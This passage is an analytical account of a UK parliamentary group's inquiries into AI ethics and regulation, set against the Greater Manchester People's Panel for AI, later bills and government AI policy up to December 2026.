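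Three researchers at the university, two of whom had worked on the inquiry, began a survey of public attitudes in May 2021. *The Ethical Landscape of Data and Artificial Intelligence* (Crockett, Colyer and Latham, 2022) reports that trust among the first 40 participants varied with the application and its context. The sample was small and recruited mostly online, and the researchers did not compare local with national bodies. Still, the result fits the fire service example better than it fits the theory.

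People want to know why someone needs their data, and this seems easier to explain to the users of a particular service than to the whole country. That is a decent reason to consult locally, though local people may well say no.

### One region as evidence for the country

The main example of local success is the Greater Manchester AI Foundry, a scheme in which four universities help small firms to use AI. In July 2020 it won £3 million of European funding for three years. The scheme aimed to work with at least 170 firms. Staff would first look for firms that could grow by using AI, and analysts working under researchers would then build prototypes for at least 33 of them.

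These were targets, because the money had arrived a month after the inquiry's first roundtable. Tindale and Muirhead say the same model had already worked in a cyber security project, but give no results for that either.

Greater Manchester is also unusual. Its digital and creative businesses employ 86,000 people, the largest such cluster outside London, and it had a combined authority with a digital strategy already in place, while much of England had no combined authority in 2021. Tindale and Muirhead accept that other areas may not have the universities or the money to copy the Foundry, and suggest that some could instead draw up a register of local academics for firms to contact.

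Even Greater Manchester was finding this difficult. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a review of open data in the region had found that projects were falling short of high expectations, perhaps because the combined authority did not yet fully know what datasets it had.

A study of one region can still reveal practical problems that would arise anywhere. Contributors said the health service did not know who had had a flu jab at Boots or another chemist. They also thought councils could have got food to people shielding from Covid-19 sooner if they had been able to combine public health data with supermarket data. Both examples are useful evidence for better data sharing. Tindale and Muirhead make the broader claim that local public health teams curbed the virus more effectively than the national tracing service, but they give no figures. Studying a second region with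 fewer resources would have better tested whether local leadership works in general.

### A duty to do no harm

One of the report's five recommendations is for a simple national set of ethical principles, which local services and their private partners would adapt. The principles include the 2019 right to explanation and a new requirement that organisations involve citizens from the start of an AI system's design and at regular stages afterwards.

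They also include a duty to "do no harm", which Tindale and Muirhead compare to fiduciary duty in finance, the obligation to put another person's interests before one's own. They take it to mean that organisations should use citizens' data only for the citizens' benefit and not for shareholders' gain. This is far stricter than a duty not to harm anyone. A council that compares its records to catch benefit fraud does not benefit the person it catches, and a private contractor expects to make a profit even when residents gain. The comparison with finance is also loose, since a British bank does not ordinarily owe its customers a fiduciary duty.

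Equifax gave a more practical example from the United States, where a lender that uses an algorithm to reject an applicant must give the four or five main factors that lowered the score, so the applicant can try to correct them. Equifax said this obligation rules out opaque models. The company was describing its own products and was among the group's funders when the report came out, but the example shows that a legal duty to explain can affect how a firm designs its software.

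### Open data, local strategies and procurement

Central government would publish open datasets in standard formats that councils and companies could use. One participant estimated that 95% of the work in data analysis is making the data usable, so it makes sense for government to do this once for everybody.

Deciding what to publish is difficult. Tindale and Muirhead want to stop companies from exploiting citizens' data without being open about it, but an open licence normally lets anyone use the data for profit. This matters less for bus timetables than for data about people. One suggestion to the inquiry was to add council tax payments to credit records, which would help people who pay on time and hurt those who fall behind.

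Combined authorities and other local bodies would also write technology strategies with universities and business groups. Citizens would take part throughout, and small firms would get access to expertise they could not afford alone.

The recommendation on procurement is probably the most useful, because public bodies could start acting on it without a new law. Their AI contracts would require citizen involvement, and continuous testing and monitoring while the product was in use. A single check at purchase can miss problems that appear later, when the data or the population changes. A Cambridge academic gave the inquiry the example of South Korea, whose government removed some details of people's movements from its contact-tracing app after surveys showed that it had asked for too much.

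The 2019 recommendations didn't include testing, so this is an improvement. But Tindale and Muirhead don't specify who would do the testing or what would happen if a product failed. If suppliers tested their own products, the public would gain little protection. Small firms already struggle to win public contracts, as the inquiry heard, and would find the extra requirements hardest to meet.

### The National Data Ethics Council

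The remaining recommendation was for a Cabinet committee called the National Data Ethics Council. A Cabinet minister would chair it, and its members would be ministers and senior people from local government, industry and academia. The CDEI would support it through a new working group on the regions. A House of Lords committee had called for a Cabinet committee on AI in December 2020, and Tindale and Muirhead added the idea of including outside members.

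As a Cabinet committee, the council would have had an advantage over an advisory body, because its ministers could get their departments to act. But Cabinet committees normally consist of ministers and meet in private, so the council would not have done much for transparency. A prime minister could also have abolished it at any time, which was Policy Connect's own worry about the CDEI. Although the inquiry was about involving citizens, the proposed membership did not include any.

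Another problem is that Tindale and Muirhead proposed a committee, a working group and a strategy for each area, although they agreed with contributors that there were already too many frameworks. A representative of Visa had counted more than 100 on AI ethics worldwide, and others had said that individuals and small firms could not find their way through the rules.

A committee that coordinates policy is different from another list of principles, and might even get rid of a few, so this is not quite a contradiction. The local strategies are the bigger difficulty. Tindale and Muirhead hold that someone in Barrow should not have fewer data rights than someone in Basingstoke, but also that national frameworks cannot capture local values. A company selling the same software in both towns could face two sets of ethical expectations, and Tindale and Muirhead do not explain which should prevail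 when local values conflict with national principles.

### What the government did with the proposals

Policy Connect had begun to promote the council before the report came out. In December 2020 it responded to the government's consultation on a draft National Data Strategy, and it described its response as supportive overall. Eve Lugg, its policy manager for data, later said the response had asked for more emphasis on ethics, a clear role for local authorities (with a National Data Ethics Council as a suggestion), and a section of the strategy on equality. She gave this summary around the time of a webinar on 25 May 2021, which Policy Connect said the group held to discuss the newly released strategy.

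The government never set up the council. The group's next report, *An Ethical AI Future* (Muirhead, 2023), did not repeat the proposal and drew on the 2021 report only for its advice on open data.

Tindale and Muirhead had also wanted the law to require the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) to work with local authorities, and events in Greater Manchester that year support their view. In January 2021 the CDEI agreed to give the combined authority comprehensive advice on the ethics of its data. It then reviewed its strategy, dropped the plan and published a short guidance note in December instead, according to the note. A legal duty would have made the plan harder to drop, although without enough staff the CDEI might have produced the same short note.

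In autumn 2021 Policy Connect held roundtables with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on changes to data protection law. The first was on 14 October, according to its *DCMS data consultation* (2021), and it planned another for 11 November. Participants at the first asked why the government wanted to reform the law when it could issue more guidance, and how the changes would affect groups protected by equality law. Policy Connect says Lugg took their points to a roundtable with the minister on 3 November. It then submitted a written response based partly on the 2019 and 2021 reports.

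This was real access, but many others had it too. The Institute for Government (2021) held a similar roundtable and explained that the department had asked civil society organisations and others to arrange such events. The government counted almost 3,000 responses and more than 40 roundtables in a ministerial answer (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*). It would be very hard to trace any part of the eventual law to Policy Connect's contribution.

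### The People's Panel for AI

The inquiry recommended involving citizens, and the project that came closest to this began in Greater Manchester in July 2022. Manchester Metropolitan University held three roadshows in Salford and Stockport, recruited nine residents there and gave them two days of training on data, AI and ethics. The residents then questioned businesses and researchers in four sessions.

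*Building Trust* (Crockett, Latham and colleagues, 2023) describes how a two-hour session works. A business presents its product for 20 minutes and takes questions. The panel then withdraws for 25 minutes to list the product's intended and unintended consequences and consider how to reduce the harmful ones. The panel's chair reports back, and the business later gets the comments in writing.

The pilot cost about £10,000 plus time given in kind. After the roadshows, participants were on average 29% more confident about questioning a company that had used their data in an automated decision. Of the businesses and researchers who took part, 57% said the panel had influenced their ethical practices or product design, but with only four sessions, that percentage represents a handful of people. The paper's favourable comments from businesses come from two of its co-authors, who worked for firms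 that had presented to the panel. The firms took part voluntarily and could ignore the advice, whereas under the 2021 procurement recommendation their contracts would have included citizen involvement.

No available source describes the panel as a result of the inquiry. Neither the paper nor the university's project page mentions the inquiry, and a conference biography, IGPP's *Keeley Crockett*, lists both among Crockett's work without connecting them. Crockett helped to run the inquiry and co-founded the panel, and Luke Abberley, another of the paper's authors, had attended the first roundtable. The inquiry may well have encouraged them, but Crockett was already doing public engagement on AI at a Manchester museum in 2018.

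The panel has outlasted its original grant. Kaleem (2024) reports in *Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI continues to inspire and grow* that Manchester City Council adopted the panel in 2024 and held five roadshows in the north of the city. By the time McMillan and Fairweather (2025) presented the project at a civic technology conference, the city's digital strategy team was leading it, and residents were questioning local service managers about their plans for AI.

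## The 2022–23 inquiry into AI regulation and the group's return to AI in 2026

The first two inquiries were mainly about public services. The third, which Policy Connect ran from September 2022 to May 2023, was about how Britain should regulate AI in general, including in private companies. During those months OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the government published a white paper setting out its plans for regulating AI. Oona Muirhead, a fellow of Policy Connect, wrote the inquiry's report, *An Ethical AI Future*, which came out on 19 June 2023, two days before the government's consultation on the white paper closed.

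Zeichner, Lord Holmes and Lord Clement-Jones co-chaired the inquiry, which held four evidence sessions between January and April 2023. Muirhead lists more than 40 organisations that gave evidence, including Microsoft, Amazon, the ICO, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The list includes the Confederation of British Industry, which represents employers, but no trade unions, even though several of the harms in the report affect workers and job applicants.

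### The white paper

The white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles: roughly, safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields, so the Financial Conduct Authority, for example, would deal with AI in banks. The government did not want a new law at first, though it might later give regulators a duty to take account of the principles. It would centrally monitor how well the system worked.

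There was a decent case for this, since existing regulators know their industries and a detailed AI law written in early 2023 would probably have dated quickly. Muirhead accepted the principles and much of the government's analysis, but objected that nobody would have to follow a principle unless another law covered it. Existing laws covered privacy and safety but mostly not algorithmic transparency. Some industries also had no regulator, while others had several, and contributors thought it unrealistic to expect a company to deal with three. Clement-Jones and Amer (2023) had made similar points in *Ethical AI is guided by regulation, delivers innovation and fosters growth* shortly before the report came out, and wanted any central function to have a basis in law.

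The inquiry's main argument to a government worried about growth was that clear rules encourage investment. The best evidence came from councils, many of which were unwilling to use AI until they knew how to check a system and audit its effects. Muirhead also cites a survey of 3,500 small and medium-sized businesses in six countries, in which British firms were more cautious about AI software than American or French ones. The survey is weak support for the argument, because American firms had no national AI law either.

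### How the proposals would apply to a recruitment tool

Equality and data protection law both apply to hiring, so Muirhead's description of AI recruitment as unregulated is not quite right. But no regulator had to approve software that ranks job applicants before it was sold to employers.

Under the 2023 proposals, the firm's directors would have a new legal duty to take account of "doing no harm", alongside their existing duty to promote the company's success. One person on the board would be accountable for checks on AI and ethics. Because the firm has more than 250 employees, it would need an ethics committee of technical staff, ethics experts and people who deal with customers to advise the board. If the tool counted as high-risk, the board would have to make a formal "go/no go" decision before releasing it.

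To help it decide, the firm could test the tool in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial in realistic conditions, and look for problems such as bias against women or older applicants. It could also consult a people's panel like the one in Greater Manchester. Both steps would be optional. A council considering buying the tool could insist on an independent certificate that it met the standards for its sector.

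After the release, a new National AI Centre could investigate if it had reasonable cause to suspect harm. It could demand information from the firm and, if there was evidence of serious harm, ask a minister for an immediate injunction against the tool. An applicant with a complaint could go to a single ombudsman instead of working out which regulator to approach. Firms that behaved recklessly might face prosecution.

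These proposals have more force than the 2019 "licence to operate", which carried no obvious penalty. The sign-off would cost little, and directors could not easily claim afterwards that they hadn't known what they were releasing. But the people who will profit from selling the tool would still decide whether it is fit to sell, and they would not have to test it for bias in a sandbox first.

A rejected applicant also could not normally sue directors for ignoring this duty, because British directors generally owe their duties to the company. Muirhead accepts that outside enforcement is a necessary backstop, and suggests that companies could start by reporting each year on their AI governance and any incidents.

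The threshold of 250 employees is also a poor guide to risk. A firm of 40 people could sell the same tool to just as many employers without having an ethics committee. Muirhead reasonably wanted to spare small firms costs that only large ones can easily bear, but the number of people a tool affects would be a better test than the number its maker employs.

### The missing definitions

Most of these duties depend on what "harm" and "high-risk" mean, which Muirhead left for a later consultation to define. The recruitment firm would not know whether the sign-off applied until it knew whether its tool was high-risk. The EU's draft AI Act dealt with this by listing types of high-risk use, including recruitment. Such lists go out of date, and Muirhead wanted duties that would still apply as the technology changed. But if each board judged the risk for itself, it could avoid the sign-off by deciding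 that its product was low-risk.

"Harm" is harder to define. Even an accurate hiring tool screens out most applicants for a job, and each of them loses something. A duty to do no harm can't forbid that, so it has to mean unfair or avoidable harm, and people will disagree about which harms those are. The 2021 report had compared the duty to a fiduciary one. The 2023 version would only require directors to "take account of" it, which is more realistic, but a firm might comply just by recording in its minutes that it had considered the problem.

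The government has still not settled the question. *Guardrails for growth*, a report the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published in November 2026, covers ten gaps in British policy on AI safety, starting with the definition of harms and acceptable risks.

### The National AI Centre

Contributors agreed that Britain needed some central body for AI, but disagreed about whether it should regulate. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the ICO feared overlap and confusion, since human rights and personal data were already their responsibility. Companies in well-regulated industries such as finance and medical devices did not think their sectors needed another regulator. Other contributors were more concerned about sectors with no regulator, and about people who did not know where to complain.

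Muirhead proposed a coordinating body, the National AI Centre, which would bring the existing regulators together, look for gaps and overlaps between them, and watch for new risks. It would also lend out its experts, for instance to the Health and Safety Executive after an accident with a robot. An Act of Parliament would set it up, and its first staff would come from the CDEI and similar bodies.

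In the recruitment case, the Commission would still handle discrimination and the ICO would still handle the applicants' data, while the Centre would make sure one of them acted. This meets the regulators' objection only as long as the Centre sticks to coordination. But the recommendation is for a body with "strong regulatory authority", and Muirhead allows for it to regulate directly later. It is unclear whose view would prevail if the ICO was satisfied with the tool and the Centre was not.

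The model was the National Cyber Security Centre, which the government had formed by merging several scattered units. Muirhead considers it a success but concedes that it is not a regulator and has no statute of its own. This makes it an awkward precedent, because it seems to show that a central body can do well without regulatory powers or its own statute. However, it has the backing of GCHQ, the intelligence agency it belongs to, and the CDEI never had similar backing.

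Policy Connect put the proposal to a Commons committee again in March 2025, this time with expert advice and help with skills as the Centre's first functions. Existing regulators would probably find this version easier to accept. The Centre would also be much like the old CDEI, whose successor the government had closed two months earlier, but it would sit outside government.

### International rules and the rejection of a pause

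The international recommendations were for closer work with the EU and the United States, wider adoption of Britain's algorithmic transparency standard, and a convention on AI ethics with a supporting watchdog, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Companies mostly wanted compatible rules. The recruitment firm, for example, would want one set of tests that satisfied both British and EU requirements.

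In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest. Muirhead dismissed the pause in one sentence as unenforceable and likely to give a greater lead to developers who cared less about ethics.

Both objections are reasonable, but they also apply to the proposed convention. Muirhead thought it naive to expect every country to sign one, and doubted Russia's intentions in particular. The defence offered is that a convention would at least show which countries to watch. A better defence might be that companies would lose less by complying with a convention than by pausing. A lab that pauses alone gives up its lead, while a company that meets a safety standard can keep selling its product and may win customers by doing so.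 It is still odd that the report gave so much space to a nuclear-style watchdog without considering whether inspectors could verify that labs had paused.

Support in Parliament for stopping some AI development has since grown. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

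### Sponsors, and whose views these are

The inquiry's sponsors were the insurer Zurich, the accountancy and consulting firm EY, Jisc, and Bright Data, which sells tools for collecting data from the web. Their staff held five of the 14 places on the steering group. At the third evidence session, the only speakers named besides Lord Clement-Jones came from Zurich and Jisc. Three of the sponsors also had someone on the panel at the report's launch in Parliament.

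The sponsors had interests in the outcome, though nothing shows that anyone broke the group's code on sponsorship. Muirhead expected the new rules to create many advisory, consultancy and audit roles, and EY sells all three services. A passage on training data calls for public data to be "readily accessible" and cites an article in *Fortune* apparently by Or Lenchner, Bright Data's member of the steering group. BCS, the professional body for IT, also had a seat on the steering group but was not a sponsor. The proposal that AI professionals should have to register matches one in a paper that BCS had published in May 2023.

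There are innocent explanations for all of this. Independent audit is a common remedy when firms would otherwise check themselves, and many people with no commercial interest in it recommend it. Finance companies, whose business is close to Zurich's, tended to think that regulation of their sector already worked well, but Muirhead still recommended a central body. Even so, the recommendations would be easier to trust if fewer of the people steering the inquiry had worked for its sponsors.

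It is also hard to tell whose recommendations they are. A notice at the front of the report attributes the views to "the author and Policy Connect", but a notice at the back and Policy Connect's press release, *Parliamentarians set out proposals for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute them to the group. The three co-chairs signed a foreword that supports the main proposals, so it seems fair to treat those as their views. It is unclear whether they or the other officers agreed with details such as the 250-employee threshold.

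### The two peers' bills

The two peers among the co-chairs later introduced their own bills. Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, of November 2023, is the closer of the two to the report. It would set up an AI Authority to keep regulators aligned and deal with gaps between them, according to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*. This is much the same job as the National AI Centre's. The bill also provides for sandboxes and for a designated AI officer in businesses that develop or use AI.

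The bill leaves out the ethics committee and the board's sign-off, but businesses would have to let accredited independent auditors examine their systems, including the recruitment tool. Companies that train AI would also have to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they had used.

The bill reached its third reading in the Lords on 10 May 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023), but fell because of the general election. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, but Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows no progress beyond first reading. Whittaker points out in *AI Regulations for the UK?* that the text had not changed and that relatively few bills of this kind become law.

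Lord Clement-Jones's bill, introduced in September 2024, covers only algorithms in the public sector. Public authorities would have to assess a system's impact before using it and meet transparency standards. A council that bought the recruitment tool would have to assess it, but a private employer would not. The bill's scope is closer to that of the 2019 inquiry than the 2023 one.

Holmes has continued to press for a general AI law. In *the urgent need for uk ai legislation now*, he argues that having multiple regulators without AI expertise amounts to having no competent regulator. On 4 June 2026 he told the Lords that Britain needed a cross-sector AI bill immediately (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026).

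### The human rights committee's report

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has formal powers, came to similar conclusions. The committee of MPs and peers, chaired by Sobel, had received over 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The regulator would be a single independent statutory body, and people could take their concerns about AI to it.

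The Joint Committee on Human Rights would be much stricter than the group. In 2023 Muirhead left the decision to release a high-risk system with the company's board. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee argues that some high-risk systems should need prior approval and that the law should ban uses incompatible with human rights.

The committee also wants duties at every stage of the supply chain, because developers are too free to pass liability on to their customers. In the recruitment case, an employer can see which candidates the tool rejects but may be unable to find out why, so it makes sense for the developer to carry more of the responsibility. Muirhead had recognised that systems bought from outside are hard to test, but described regulating them as a complex issue that needed more work.

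Prior approval would deal with the conflict of interest in the board's sign-off. But it would be slow unless the regulator had enough experts, and slow regulators were one of industry's main complaints in 2023. Regulators told the committee in February 2026 that new powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). At least 13 regulators had some responsibility for AI by then.

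The government had two months to respond to the committee, which, unlike an all-party group, has a right to a reply. By 1 December the government had missed the 14 November deadline, and campaigners complained about this to Burnham in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

### Government policy by December 2026

Labour came to power in 2024 with a manifesto commitment on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The promised bill, which would hardly have affected recruitment tools, has not appeared. One witness complained in evidence to a parliamentary committee that the consultation was late and that the bill would probably be too narrow to deal with systems like ChatGPT.

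When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, the minister pointed to a "regulation for growth" bill (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Burnham became prime minister soon afterwards and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at Cabinet meetings. In a letter to a Commons committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit the government to any of them. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to the Commons on 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised stronger cyber defences and a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents.

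On 30 November Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement, including human control and independent checks on developers. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but did not announce an AI bill.

Some of this is close to what the group had wanted. The international agreement resembles the convention in the 2023 report, and the Cabinet committee resembles the one proposed in 2021. The AI Security Institute, which grew out of a taskforce that the government launched alongside the white paper, has more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models. But it has no statutory powers, and developers cooperate voluntarily. It also concentrates on the most capable systems, so it would probably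 never contact the firm with the recruitment tool.

### Copyright and work

The renamed group's 2026 programme took up two subjects that the 2023 report had largely passed over. Policy Connect lists a session on AI, copyright and the creative industries for 23 June 2026. Three months earlier, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, of which Holmes is a member, had reported on the same subject. According to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), the committee concluded that creators were threatened by widespread unlicensed use of their work and a lack of transparency, and that copyright law was not out of date. The 2023 report had called for more data to be available for training AI and made no recommendation on copyright.

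The group scheduled a session on AI and work for 9 November 2026. Muirhead had mentioned delivery workers penalised by tracking software that could not recognise why they were late, and had suggested putting employee representatives on company ethics committees, but left the wider question of skills for later.
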